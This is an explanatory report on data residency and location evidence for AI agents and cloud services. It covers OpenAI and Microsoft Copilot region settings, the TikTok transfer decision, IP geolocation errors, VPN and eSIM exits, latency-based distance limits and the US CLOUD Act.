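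Data residency is available in ten regions: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Inference residency is available only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A hospital in Osaka that sets its region to Japan therefore has its data stored in Japan, but has no guarantee of where the model processes its patients' files. "Europe" here means the EEA plus Switzerland, so choosing it wouldn't satisfy a contract that restricts data to the EEA.

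If the Munich firm sets both fields to Europe and uploads the visa application, OpenAI's terms work out as follows.

1. **Login and routing** may take place outside Europe.
2. **Text extraction** may also take place outside Europe. OpenAI classes it as CPU processing, which inference residency doesn't cover. This step reads every word of the document, passport number included.
3. **Inference** takes place on GPUs in the EEA or Switzerland.
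4. **Storage** of the file and the conversation, with backups, stays in the region. Workspace names, settings, billing information and user logins may not.
5. **Calls to outside services** fall under the other provider's own terms. This covers apps, MCP servers and web browsing.

A check that sees "inference region: Europe" and concludes that the document never left Europe could therefore produce a false pass even before the agent calls any tool. OpenAI states on its help page that inference residency does not keep all processing in the region. It applies a change of setting only to new conversations, so an old conversation can continue under the earlier setting after the settings page shows the new one. It also excludes new features from the commitment unless it has listed them.

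With agents, the last item in the list becomes the largest. If a ChatGPT workspace with European settings connects to the translation tool, its own copy of the text is stored in Europe, but storage of the other copy depends on what the translation company offers. For "dots", a ChatGPT feature that can use a cloud computer, OpenAI says the residency settings don't require all of that computer's activity to stay in the region. In the Emirates, OpenAI doesn't offer workspace agents to customers with inference residency.

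Developers who build their own agents use OpenAI's programming interface (API) instead. OpenAI sets the region for each project, and again offers regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the Emirates. In the other seven regions, it may process and temporarily store content elsewhere. It charges 10% more for regional endpoints on newer models. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers outside the US region must get approval for logs that exclude their content. Even then, OpenAI keeps an image for human review if its scanner suspects child sexual abuse material.

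Some of the API's limits would be easy to miss:

- Data residency excludes "system data", and OpenAI counts the schema for structured outputs as system data. A schema is the form the model must fill in. A developer who lists client names as the permitted answers in a schema puts those names outside the commitment.
- OpenAI takes no responsibility for movement caused by the location of the customer's own machines. An agent that runs in Oregon and calls the European endpoint has already brought the data to Oregon.
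- A project without a fixed region can choose one per request, through the web address. A call to the address that starts with "eu." gets European processing, and the same call to the ordinary address has no restriction. Checking the account once is therefore not enough, and the software has to check the address of each call.

Relying on region settings also blocks permitted transfers. A rule that customer data may go only to services with a European region would stop the Munich firm from sending a guest's name to an inn in Japan, although the EU's adequacy decision for Japan permits the transfer.

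Where data are stored and processed can depend more on how a customer gets access to a model than on the model itself. According to Cornelißen, in August 2026 customers who bought Claude directly from Anthropic could choose only "us" or "global" for inference, with a 10% surcharge for "us", and could store data only in the United States. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud could choose a European region. Microsoft's customers had a third arrangement, which is changing this month.

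### Flex routing and Claude in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a contractual promise to European customers to store and process data from Microsoft 365 and some other online products in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). It applies to Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Teams and other Microsoft products. In 2026 Microsoft introduced two exceptions that administrators control through settings, some of which it turned on by default.

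The first is flex routing, under which Microsoft may run inference for European Copilot customers in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. Stored data stay inside the boundary, apart from limited pseudonymised data (records with names replaced by codes) that Microsoft may keep elsewhere for security and operations. However, substantial data still leave the boundary for inference. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* explains that Copilot attaches relevant emails, files and metadata to the prompt before inference, and all of it goes to the model.

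Eligibility depends on the customer's sign-up location, regardless of who is using the account or which document is involved. If an American parent company opened the account for its French subsidiary, the subsidiary would not see the setting. Office 365 IT Pros notes that customers elsewhere in the world cannot opt out of such routing. Customers who bought Microsoft's "multi-geo" option, which lets a company keep different employees' data in different regions, don't have the setting either.

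Flex routing also raises a problem under the EU transfer rules. An administrator can allow or refuse it, but can't choose among the three countries. The list of adequacy decisions that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) published in May 2025 includes the United States and Canada but not Australia. If a separate company runs the Australian servers, requests that go there need standard contractual clauses or another ground. So an administrator who allows flex routing accepts destinations with different legal positions, and the one a request goes to depends on demand at the time.

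The default for flex routing has been confusing. Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 says it is on for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026, and refers older customers to the notices in their accounts. Office 365 IT Pros reported that it would switch on for existing customers on 17 April, but some readers replied that their notices said it was off. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* gives the likely reason. Microsoft told a Dutch news site that large companies, schools and public bodies might have to opt in, while others have to opt out. Two companies in the same street could therefore have opposite defaults. Topedia Blog's *Flex routing extends to Power Platform environments* reported that the default would extend on 4 May to Power Platform, where companies build their own agents, unless an administrator had already refused flex routing for Copilot.

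The second exception is Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning it handles customer data under Microsoft's contract. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, noted in June that requests to Claude left Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, mainly in the United States. Microsoft therefore excluded Claude from the Data Boundary and left it off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

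Even with the general Claude setting off, Claude could be working on a company's spreadsheets in the United States, because Microsoft had a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. This setting was on by default for European and British customers who joined after 25 March. Many existing customers also had it switched on, with processing outside the boundary from 4 May, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*.

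Both arrangements are about to end. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary by the end of the year. He said Claude was off by default for these customers. On 14 November, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that on 9 December Microsoft would turn Claude on for every EU and EFTA customer that had made no choice, and remove the option that limits it to Office apps.

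The table gives the position in the first week of December 2026 for customers in the EU and EFTA.

| Setting | Default before 9 December | Where the work happens if it is on | From 9 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex routing, customer joined after 25 March 2026 | On | US, Canada or Australia at peak times | No change announced |
| Flex routing, older customer | On or off, depending on Microsoft's notice | The same | No change announced |
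| Claude across Copilot | Off | Outside the boundary, moving inside by the end of 2026 | On, unless an administrator has disabled it |
| Claude in Office apps only | On for customers who joined after 25 March and many others | Outside the boundary | Microsoft retires the option |
| Claude models that require data retention, such as Claude Fable 5 | Off | Anthropic stores the data under its own terms | Off |

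Microsoft has announced that the move into the boundary will happen in December but hasn't given a day. A customer that makes no choice could therefore have Claude turned on for some days while its requests still go to the United States, although Microsoft may well complete the move first. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK customers will also get Claude automatically, but with processing in the United States, because the Data Boundary doesn't include the UK.

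The models that require retention are unusual because selecting one from a menu changes the contract. Anthropic keeps the data, mostly for up to 30 days, according to Constantin, and Microsoft's data protection terms don't apply to that storage. Similarly, under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, data that a customer's AI application sends to Bing to find supporting material leave the customer's geographic boundary.

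A company can respond by setting every option explicitly instead of accepting the default. Microsoft, for instance, has said it will respect a customer's decision to disable Claude, so the setting will change only for customers who never touched it. If a program recorded "Claude: off" in November by reading the default, that record would be wrong by mid-December, even though nobody at the company had changed the setting.

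### TikTok and remote access from China

TikTok is the best-documented case of a company relying on storage location. Its owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, and European regulators wanted to know whether European users' data reached China. TikTok answered that it stored the data on servers in Singapore and the United States and that staff in China only viewed the data remotely.

The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025) explains how the argument failed. China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses and extra security measures. TikTok itself found that parts of Chinese law, including the Counter-Espionage Law and the National Intelligence Law, fell short of EU standards. But it interpreted Chinese law as territorial, meaning the authorities could compel people in China to hand over only data stored there, not data they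 viewed remotely.

The regulator disagreed because remote access meant that data were processed on computers in China. TikTok had therefore assessed the wrong situation and couldn't show that the clauses and extra measures gave users protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The regulator did not have to prove that any Chinese authority had obtained the data, because TikTok was responsible for verifying the protection and had not done so.

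The Commission announced its decision on 2 May 2025 and fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for the privacy policy in force until December 2022, which did not name China or mention the remote access. The Commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months, and to stop processing in China any data that were there because of the remote access.

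The storage claim was also wrong. In February 2025, more than three years into the inquiry, TikTok discovered that it had stored some European data on servers in China. It told the regulator in April and said it had since deleted the data. The fine covers only the remote access. In July 2025 the Data Protection Commission opened a second inquiry into the stored data, which it describes in *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025).

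The remote access has continued. Ireland's High Court suspended the ban in November 2025, and RTÉ reported in April 2026 that the Supreme Court had confirmed that TikTok could continue the transfers during its appeal.

An agent can transfer data abroad through remote access, as TikTok's staff did. If it runs on a server in Shenzhen and queries a database in Frankfurt, the rows it reads arrive in Shenzhen, although the database's region is still set to Germany. Such transfers may also be hard for customers to detect. A formal inquiry did not catch TikTok's error about its own servers, even though the regulator had legal powers to demand answers. A customer who asks a vendor where its data are has much weaker means of catching a mistake, even an honest one.

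### Evidence beyond the setting

Customers usually also rely on audits. The GDPR gives a company that hires a processor the right to inspect it, but large cloud providers generally answer such requests with reports from outside auditors. For a "SOC 2 Type II" report, an accounting firm tests over several months whether the provider's controls worked. Germany's cyber security agency publishes criteria for cloud services, known as C5, that deal with location more directly. They require providers to let customers choose, from the options in the contract, where their data, including backups, are processed and stored.

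Auditors take samples, and the provider largely decides which services they examine. An audit report also describes a past period, so an audit of Copilot that ended in March 2026 could not have covered flex routing as it worked in May. To check remote access, which was the central issue in TikTok's case, a customer needs records of who opened the data and from which country. An audit of the data centre's location would not supply them.

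Hardware attestation gives more immediate evidence. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and some Nvidia AI chips, can run software in an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A customer can then check what is running there:

1. The customer's software sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip returns a report that contains the number and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that belongs to that chip.
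3. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

The random number rules out an old report, the signature identifies a genuine chip, and the fingerprint identifies the software. If the customer can inspect that software and sees that it writes no logs and gives staff no way in, the report is evidence about logs and remote access, which can answer some residency questions indirectly. The report does not show where the chip is, because a chip has no dependable way to detect its location.

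In 2015 the US standards agency NIST published *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, a proof of concept and one of several attempts to tie cloud computing tasks to a location. The operator writes a location tag into a security chip on each server, and management software refuses to start a task unless the tag matches the customer's rule. This prevents the accidental use of a server in the wrong country. But the tag only records where the operator says the server is, and it doesn't change if someone moves the server.

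An independent inspector could instead visit a data centre, record the identity of each chip there and publish the list. A signed report from a listed chip would then show that the answer came from a machine that stood in that building on the day of the visit. Measuring how long the chip takes to return a signed reply can also set a maximum distance for where it is now.

All of these methods depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from current Intel machines using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and is placed between the processor and its memory. Someone with the key can produce valid reports from anywhere. The attack needs physical access to the server, which outside hackers seldom have but the operator does, and the operator is usually the party a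 customer is checking when it wants proof of location.

Attestation also covers only the machine that provides it. Proof that the GPUs are in Frankfurt would not show the Munich firm where another server extracted the text of the visa application. If a translation tool offered no attestation, the firm would have nothing to check.

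## Finding where a person or machine is

A company can read the region setting of a cloud service it pays for, but it has no such setting for a stranger who opens its website or for the server behind a tool its agent has just found. It does have their IP addresses, because each side of an internet connection needs the other's address to reply. IP geolocation means estimating a place from that address, usually by looking it up in a commercial database.

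Many rules depend on where a person is. Mississippi requires social networks to check the age of users in the state. Australia has barred under-16s from accounts on some social networks since December 2025, and a network can obey only if it knows which users are in Australia. The GDPR can cover a foreign company because it offers goods to people in the EU.

### How a database arrives at a country

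A telephone number that begins with 61 is Australian. Huston (2025) explains in *Where are you?* that IP addresses have no such country prefix, so the companies that sell location data have to map addresses to places using several kinds of evidence.

IP geolocation starts with the record of who holds an address. Regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to network operators and publish a country code for each block. The code gives the country of the organisation that holds the block, often the location of its head office. APNIC's *IP geolocation is hard* (2026), a note from the registry for Asia and the Pacific, warns that the code does not establish where anyone uses the addresses. The code still works as a first guess, because most operators serve a single country, but it fails when a cloud company registers a block in the United States and uses it in Mumbai.

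Network operators can also publish their own location files, called geofeeds. RFC 8805, from 2020, defines the format, in which each line lists a block of addresses with a country code, a region code and a city. The line "192.0.2.0/24,DE,DE-BY,Munich," places 256 addresses in Munich. Under RFC 9632, from 2024, the operator puts the file's web address in the registry's record for the block so that others can find the file. The operator can also sign the file with a cryptographic key tied to its right to the addresses. A valid signature proves that the holder of the addresses published the file, but not that the locations in it are correct.

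Gasser's *Geofeeds in Practice* describes errors among the more than 3,000 geofeeds that IPinfo, a seller of location data, was collecting by September 2025. Some had swapped the country and region fields or given the wrong size for a block of addresses. One network had published about 100,000 entries for a single block, and together they used all 249 official country codes. VPN companies have a commercial reason to list many countries, since they advertise how many they offer.

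Location companies also send a small message to an address and time the reply (a ping), or list the machines that a message passes through on its way there (a traceroute). The names of those machines often contain an airport code, such as "fra" for Frankfurt.

MaxMind, a widely used seller of location databases, weighs all of this with its own rules and publishes one best guess at the location of each block of addresses. A website keeps a copy of the database and looks up each visitor without the visitor noticing. The copies go out of date. Iyengar and colleagues report that when an operator in Asia sells a block of addresses to one in Europe, some databases still list it in Asia for weeks or months.

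### How often the country is right

An IP address lookup returns one place, which may stand for the user, the network exit, the equipment or the legal jurisdiction. According to Huston, MaxMind tries to locate the person, while Akamai, a content delivery network, looks for the network exit so that it can pick a nearby server. Starlink, the satellite internet service, publishes a geofeed that mostly follows the customer's contract. Many of its French customers reach the internet through Germany, Italy or the UK, but the geofeed still places them in France. An aircraft using Starlink keeps the same IP address for a whole flight, even if it lands on another continent.

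The draft report by Iyengar and colleagues lists further failures:

- Mobile operators often put many customers behind one shared address. The lookup then finds the operator's gateway, which may be in a different region from the phone.
- Phones near a border can seem to jump from one country to the other.
- A database that knows only the country or state may return its geographical centre. A farm in Kansas became the recorded location of millions of addresses in this way.
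- Internet providers have no standard channel for correcting a wrong entry in someone else's database.

Even so, the workshop estimated that geofeeds give the right country more than 95% of the time. The workshop's report was still a draft in July 2026, and it records what participants said without validating it.

In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) used devices with known positions to test four databases that estimate location from IP addresses. Some devices were volunteers' measuring boxes, and others were school computers with recorded coordinates. Across 37,302 observations in 175 countries, each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. Finer locations were much less accurate. The median error was 179–207 km on mobile networks, against 3–16 km on fixed lines. In Africa, 66–72% of estimates were more than 100 km off, compared with 9–20% in Europe.

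The result under 1% needs some care, because the team tried to exclude shared addresses and VPNs, which a blocking rule has most trouble with, by removing any address that appeared in more than one place. The remaining errors were also clustered. Two databases each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, all of them on satellite connections. MaxMind publishes a radius of likely error with each estimate, but 51% of the true positions lay outside it, so the radius is not a reliable way to spot doubtful estimates.

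### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a service is allowed to serve only one country and receives 1,000,000 requests, 2% of them from outside that country. Its location lookup is right 95% of the time, both for requests from inside the country and for those from outside.

- Of the 20,000 outside requests, it stops 19,000 and lets 1,000 through.
- Of the 980,000 inside requests, it stops 49,000.

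The service blocks 68,000 requests, and 49,000 of these blocks, or 72%, are errors. The lookup is no worse at judging permitted requests than forbidden ones. There are simply 49 times as many permitted requests on which it can make a mistake. In general, if *b* is the share of requests from outside, *h* the chance that the lookup recognises one of them, and *f* the chance that it takes an inside request for an outside one, then

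share of blocks that are errors = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bh*].

The example assumes that the decision depends only on the lookup, that nobody hides their location, and that accuracy is the same in both directions. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Case, per 1,000,000 requests | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong | Forbidden requests let through |
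|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% from outside, lookup 95% right | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% | 1,000 |
| The same, lookup 99% right | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% | 200 |
| 20% from outside, lookup 95% right | 190,000 | 40,000 | 17% | 10,000 |
| 2% from outside, and half of those use a VPN with an exit inside | 9,500 | 49,000 | 84% | 10,500 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a rule that people want to get around. The lookup makes the same errors on honest users, but it misses most of the people the rule is aimed at.

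The real effect is milder for two reasons. First, a rule for the whole EEA gives the same result when two member countries are confused, and Nabi and colleagues found that many of the country errors in Europe came from spillover across a border, such as Germany recorded as France. Second, the errors fall repeatedly on the same address ranges, so 49,000 mistaken refusals might affect only a few thousand customers, though the service would never work for them.

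Huston thinks country lookups are useful enough for applying national rules, because they are cheap, available everywhere and require no one's permission. That seems right for film licences, but it is harder to accept when a mistaken block stops a patient from reaching her records.

### Yahoo! and the French court

Courts have known about these errors since 2000, when two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo! over auctions of Nazi objects on its American site. French law forbids the display of such objects, and a Paris judge ordered the company to keep people in France from seeing them. Yahoo! replied that it couldn't tell which visitors were in France.

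The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that IP addresses would identify about 70% of users in France, and that asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality would raise the total to nearly 90%. One reason for the gap was that some customers of the internet provider AOL in France appeared to be in Virginia, where the network that supplied their addresses was based. This was an early example of the registry problem. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo! three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

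The 70% and 90% figures measure only false passes, not how many people outside France the filter would have blocked. The higher figure also depends on visitors honestly answering a question they must get through to reach the page they want. Ben Laurie, one of the experts, soon published an apology in which he called the scheme easy to avoid. Yahoo! banned such items from its auctions worldwide in early 2001, so nobody learned how accurate the estimates were. But the court had accepted that a company can be required to use an imperfect test.

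### Bluesky in Mississippi

Mississippi's law would have required the American social network Bluesky to verify the age of every user in the state and get a parent's consent for anyone under 18, or risk fines of up to $10,000 per user. Bluesky announced in *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (22 August 2025) that it would instead block access from all Mississippi IP addresses. A user's state is harder to identify from an IP address than their country, and people outside Mississippi were soon blocked too.

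The measurements by Nabi and colleagues make this unsurprising. Mississippi is less than 300 km wide, and a typical mobile lookup in their data was off by about 200 km. Most of their mobile observations came from poorer countries, though, and American networks may do better. Bluesky also has an incentive to block too many people, because missing one user in Mississippi could cost it $10,000, while wrongly blocking someone in Tennessee only annoys one user.

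The block covered only Bluesky's own app. Other apps on the same protocol could make their own decisions, so a blocked user may have been able to read the same posts elsewhere. Bluesky later returned for Mississippi adults, with checks that include a photo ID or a credit card, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*. The company had replaced location estimates with identity checks, which are more accurate but much more intrusive.

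### Travel eSIMs

An eSIM is a SIM card in software, which a traveller can buy online and install in minutes. In *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025) bought eSIMs sold for international travel, installed them on two phones in the United States and recorded the IP addresses the phones received. They looked up the addresses in IPinfo's database and checked the results against two other databases.

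Their results cover 25 providers, including the American operator T-Mobile as a control. Ten of the 25 gave the phone a foreign IP address, though it never left the United States: two each in China and Poland, and one each in the Isle of Man, Singapore, Denmark, Norway, Germany and England. With a profile from Holafly, an Irish company, the phone received an address from China Mobile. The eSIMs also let the researchers stream ViuTV, which is normally unavailable in the US, without a VPN.

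The cause is an arrangement called home-routed roaming:

1. The phone connects to a local American mast.
2. The local network carries the phone's traffic to the network that issued the eSIM, which may be in another country.
3. That home network assigns the IP address and passes the traffic on to the internet.

With local breakout, the visited network instead sends the traffic straight to the internet. Travel sellers use this less often because it requires agreements with local operators.

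Here the lookup correctly locates the network exit, and the traveller has done nothing to disguise her location. She may not know which country her eSIM's home network is in. A service that places her IP address in China could refuse her under a rule about Chinese users, and companies have also banned accounts over visits to sanctioned countries. The foreign address also matters for data protection, because her traffic does pass through the foreign network.

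The researchers tested from one place in one country, so their result of ten in 25 is not a worldwide rate. The databases disagreed about one address. IPinfo and DB-IP placed it in the United States, while MaxMind placed it in the United Kingdom, perhaps because the company that holds the address is registered there.

### VPN exits that are somewhere else

VPN traffic does not always leave from the country the customer selects. In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, Dowling, Martins and Donnini tested 20 popular VPN companies. They connected to each advertised location, recorded about 150,000 exit addresses and timed replies from more than 1,200 measuring points around the world. For 17 of the 20 companies, some traffic left from a different country than the one advertised. All five companies that offered the Bahamas served it from the United States. Across all the companies, 38 countries,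 including the Bahamas and Somalia, appeared on at least one menu but never as a real exit.

Location databases often gave the country listed in the VPN's menu. In about 8,000 cases, widely used databases placed the exit server in the wrong country because the VPN company had declared that country in its registry entry or geofeed. In a sample of 736 disagreements, the median distance between the declared and measured locations was about 3,100 km.

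The three work for IPinfo, which sells a database built on its own measurements, so they have an interest in making rivals look bad. But anyone can repeat the timing tests for a given address, and older work is consistent with their findings. In research that Carnegie Mellon University described in 2018, Weinberg and his co-authors tested 2,269 proxy servers and found that a third were definitely not in the advertised country.

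Virtual exits can be legitimate, since hosting is expensive or risky in some countries. But they are a problem for compliance because the party being checked supplies the evidence of its own location. The operator of a translation tool could publish a geofeed that lists its servers in Germany, wherever they actually are, and an agent that looked up the address might well get "Germany" back.

### The address that an agent shows

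An agent that runs on the user's laptop uses the laptop's connection, so a website receives the user's IP address. Many agents instead run on the provider's servers or in a company's cloud account. The website then receives only the data centre's outgoing IP address, and even a perfectly accurate lookup of that address gives no information about the user.

Each further hop replaces the address. If a hosted agent calls the translation tool, the tool receives the address of the agent's data centre. When the tool calls its supplier in India, the supplier receives the address of the tool's servers, and nothing in the connection leads back to the customer in Japan.

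| Situation | Where the person is | Where the traffic leaves | What a lookup is likely to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Starlink customer at home | France | Often Germany, Italy or the UK | France |
| Traveller with a Holafly eSIM | United States | China Mobile's network | China |
| VPN customer who picked "Bahamas" | Anywhere | United States | Bahamas, if the database trusts the operator |
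| User of an agent hosted in Oregon | Munich | Oregon | United States |

Ordinary lookup errors affect a small share of users, but everyone who uses an agent with a given egress address is assigned the same location. In the earlier example of a service limited to one country, say Germany, if 10% of all requests now come through agents hosted in the United States, the service wrongly blocks all 98,000 German requests sent through agents and 5% of the other 882,000, for a total of 142,100. It correctly blocks 19,100 requests. The share of blocks that are errors rises from 72% to 88%. If the agents ran in Frankfurt instead, the service would admit their German users, along with every foreigner who used the same agents.

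Security checks misfire too. Iyengar and colleagues mention "impossible travel", an alarm triggered by logins from two distant countries within a short time. A woman can set it off by checking her bank account in Munich and, two minutes later, asking an agent hosted in Oregon to download a statement. Companies that sell location data also label addresses that belong to VPNs and similar relays, and a site that refuses everything that looks like a relay may turn away hosted agents wherever their users are.

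Some AI companies publish the address ranges their agents use, so a site can recognise the traffic and exempt it, but the site then has no location test for those users. The mistaken location can also change where data go, because a delivery network picks its server by apparent location, as it did when Bindl changed his.

It is also hard for an agent to determine where a tool is. Many websites sit behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which operates in 330 cities in 125 countries and announces the same addresses from many of them, so such an address has no single location. An agent in Munich that connects to one will probably reach a nearby machine, which passes the request on to the tool's own servers, and those could be anywhere. The firm's log would show a German address and a quick reply even if the translation was done in India.

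### Measuring distance by delay

Delay gives firmer evidence than a database entry, because no operator can make a signal go faster than light. In glass fibre, light covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the question, the signal had *t*/2 milliseconds for each direction, so

distance ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

NordVPN's "Bahamas" exit server responded to a measuring point in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, so it was within 27 km of that point. The nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km away. The company's "Mogadishu" exit server was within 33 km of a measuring point in Nice, thousands of kilometres from Somalia. This doesn't prove that the server was in France, because Monaco and a strip of Italy are also within that distance.

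The Munich travel firm could test its translation tool in the same way. Mumbai is about 6,300 km from Munich, so a reply from there needs at least 63 milliseconds. A reply after 20 milliseconds puts the machine within 2,000 km of Munich. That rules out India and the United States, but not Britain, Turkey or Algeria, which are all outside the EEA. A second measurement from Frankfurt could narrow it down. If the reply takes one millisecond, the machine is within 100 km of Frankfurt and therefore in Germany.

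A long delay is much weaker evidence of location than a short one. A reply after 80 milliseconds could come from a server in Mumbai or a busy one in Stuttgart. Cables take detours and routers hold messages in queues, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum possible for that delay.

Researchers often assume a lower speed to allow for this. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) examined servers that appeared to be in countries without an EU adequacy decision. It used measuring devices in those same countries to time the servers' replies, and threw out any result that implied a speed above four ninths of the speed of light, about 133 km per millisecond. That removed 89 of 598 measurements, or 15%. The lower speed makes the test stricter, but it is a rule of thumb rather than a physical limit, because a signal on an unusually direct cable could exceed it.

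A relay defeats the method by answering in place of the machine behind it. If a viewer in Hamburg uses a VPN exit in New Jersey, the exit answers a ping from New York within a few milliseconds, and the site learns only where the exit is. The site can also time a reply that only the viewer's browser can give. Hamburg is about 6,100 km from New York, so that reply takes at least 61 milliseconds longer than the ping. But a viewer in New Jersey on a bad connection might show the same gap, so the delay is a reason for suspicion, but blocking on it will add to the site's false blocks.

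A relay can hide a tool's whole supply chain. If a front server in Frankfurt answers the ping, the test covers only that server. Timing a signed reply from a particular chip, as in hardware attestation, solves part of the problem, because a relay can add time to the reply but can't remove any. Another option is to time the work itself. A correct translation that arrives within 40 milliseconds of sending the text cannot come from Mumbai. But a language model may take a second or more to translate a letter, which is more than enough time for the text to travel to India and back. No timing test can detect a copy that the tool sends on after it has replied.

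### Asking for the location

A service can also ask the user's browser or phone for its position. If the user agrees, the device can report a position based on satellite signals and nearby Wi-Fi networks, often to within a few metres. This corrects errors for honest users with unusual connections, such as the eSIM traveller or the Starlink customer. It is less effective against people who want to mislead the service, because apps that falsify a phone's position have tens of millions of downloads, according to Huston. A precise position is also far more information than most rules need. A licence for Germany depends only on whether the user is in Germany, but an exact position can reveal where they live.

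Several proposals at the workshop tried to reduce what the user reveals. In one, the browser sends only a city or region in a header on each web request, with a signature where the site needs proof. In another, a trusted verifier checks the device's position and issues a certificate that the user can show to any site. Huston points out that the device can move after the check, or its owner can copy the certificate and its key to a machine elsewhere.

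Asking for a user's location with her consent does not work in the usual way when she uses a hosted agent. If the agent's browser runs in a data centre, the site's request for a location goes to that browser, and the software controlling it can supply any coordinates. The company that runs the agent could ask the user for her country and pass it along in a header, but the site would have to trust the company, since the only other evidence would be the data centre's address.

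## Which country's law reaches the recipient

A recipient's jurisdiction means the states with legal power to order it to hand over data. Several states can have this power over one company at the same time, and the company's server may be in none of them. So even if the Munich travel firm could prove that its translation tool's server is in Frankfurt, it still wouldn't know which governments could demand the customer's file from the company that runs the server.

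### Four facts about a provider

When people place a cloud or tool provider "in" a country, they may mean any of four things:

- **The server's location**, where the machine that stores or processes the data stands.
- **The contracting company's registration**, the country under whose law the company that signs the contract exists.
- **The owner**, the person or company that controls the contracting company, often through several layers of subsidiaries.
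- **The states that can order disclosure**, which depend on the other three facts and on where the group has offices, staff and customers.

Concerns about foreign government access depend on which states can order disclosure. No network signal identifies those states, so software has to infer them, and the country on an invoice is a poor guide. The French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records a hearing on 13 May at which a Google executive told deputies that Google bills its French cloud customers from Paris, while to his knowledge Amazon's cloud business bills from Luxembourg and Microsoft from Ireland. Software that relied on invoices would place the three companies in three European countries, although all three have American parents.

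EU transfer rules give ownership little weight. The General Court held in *Bindl* that the mere risk of a foreign demand for data is not a transfer, so using a US-owned company in Luxembourg does not by itself break Chapter V. French rules on government use of commercial clouds give ownership far more weight. Ministries that put sensitive data in a commercial cloud must choose a service with SecNumCloud certification from ANSSI, France's cyber security agency. The certification requires protection from non-EU law. The Google executive accepted that his company could not qualify, because its nationality and capital are American.

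### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the case, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

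The central provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, obliges providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), an article that the law professor Peter Swire co-wrote, describes control as the determining factor instead of location. Whether an order for the text of a message reaches a provider depends on four conditions:

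1. US courts have power over the company. They have it over any company based in the US, and over a foreign one that does enough business there.
2. The company offers the public a communications service, or storage or processing by computer.
3. The company has possession, custody or control of the data.
4. A judge has issued a warrant, on probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime.

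None of them refers to where the data is stored. If a US company can log in to its Irish subsidiary's servers, or instruct the subsidiary's staff to copy a file, it probably controls that file. To find control, some US courts require a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept a practical ability to obtain it. The access rights of a tool operator's engineers may therefore matter as much as the operator's legal structure.

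The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* presents the provision as a return to established practice. According to the announcement, the Act did not change which companies are subject to US jurisdiction, and it kept the United States in line with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members must be able to compel providers in their territory to disclose data they control, wherever it is stored. The EU's 2023 "e-evidence" regulation similarly lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence regardless of where the data are.

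European ownership does not necessarily put a provider beyond the reach of foreign law either. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, reads the CLOUD Act as covering both the foreign subsidiaries of US companies and non-American companies with American customers. The second part is probably too broad, since the company must first be subject to US jurisdiction, and a single American customer would seldom be enough. But a European provider with a substantial American business could well be subject to the Act. The US is not the only country that applies its law to foreign providers. In September 2025 a court in Ontario held that OVHcloud, a French company, had to give Canadian police data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud contested the order.

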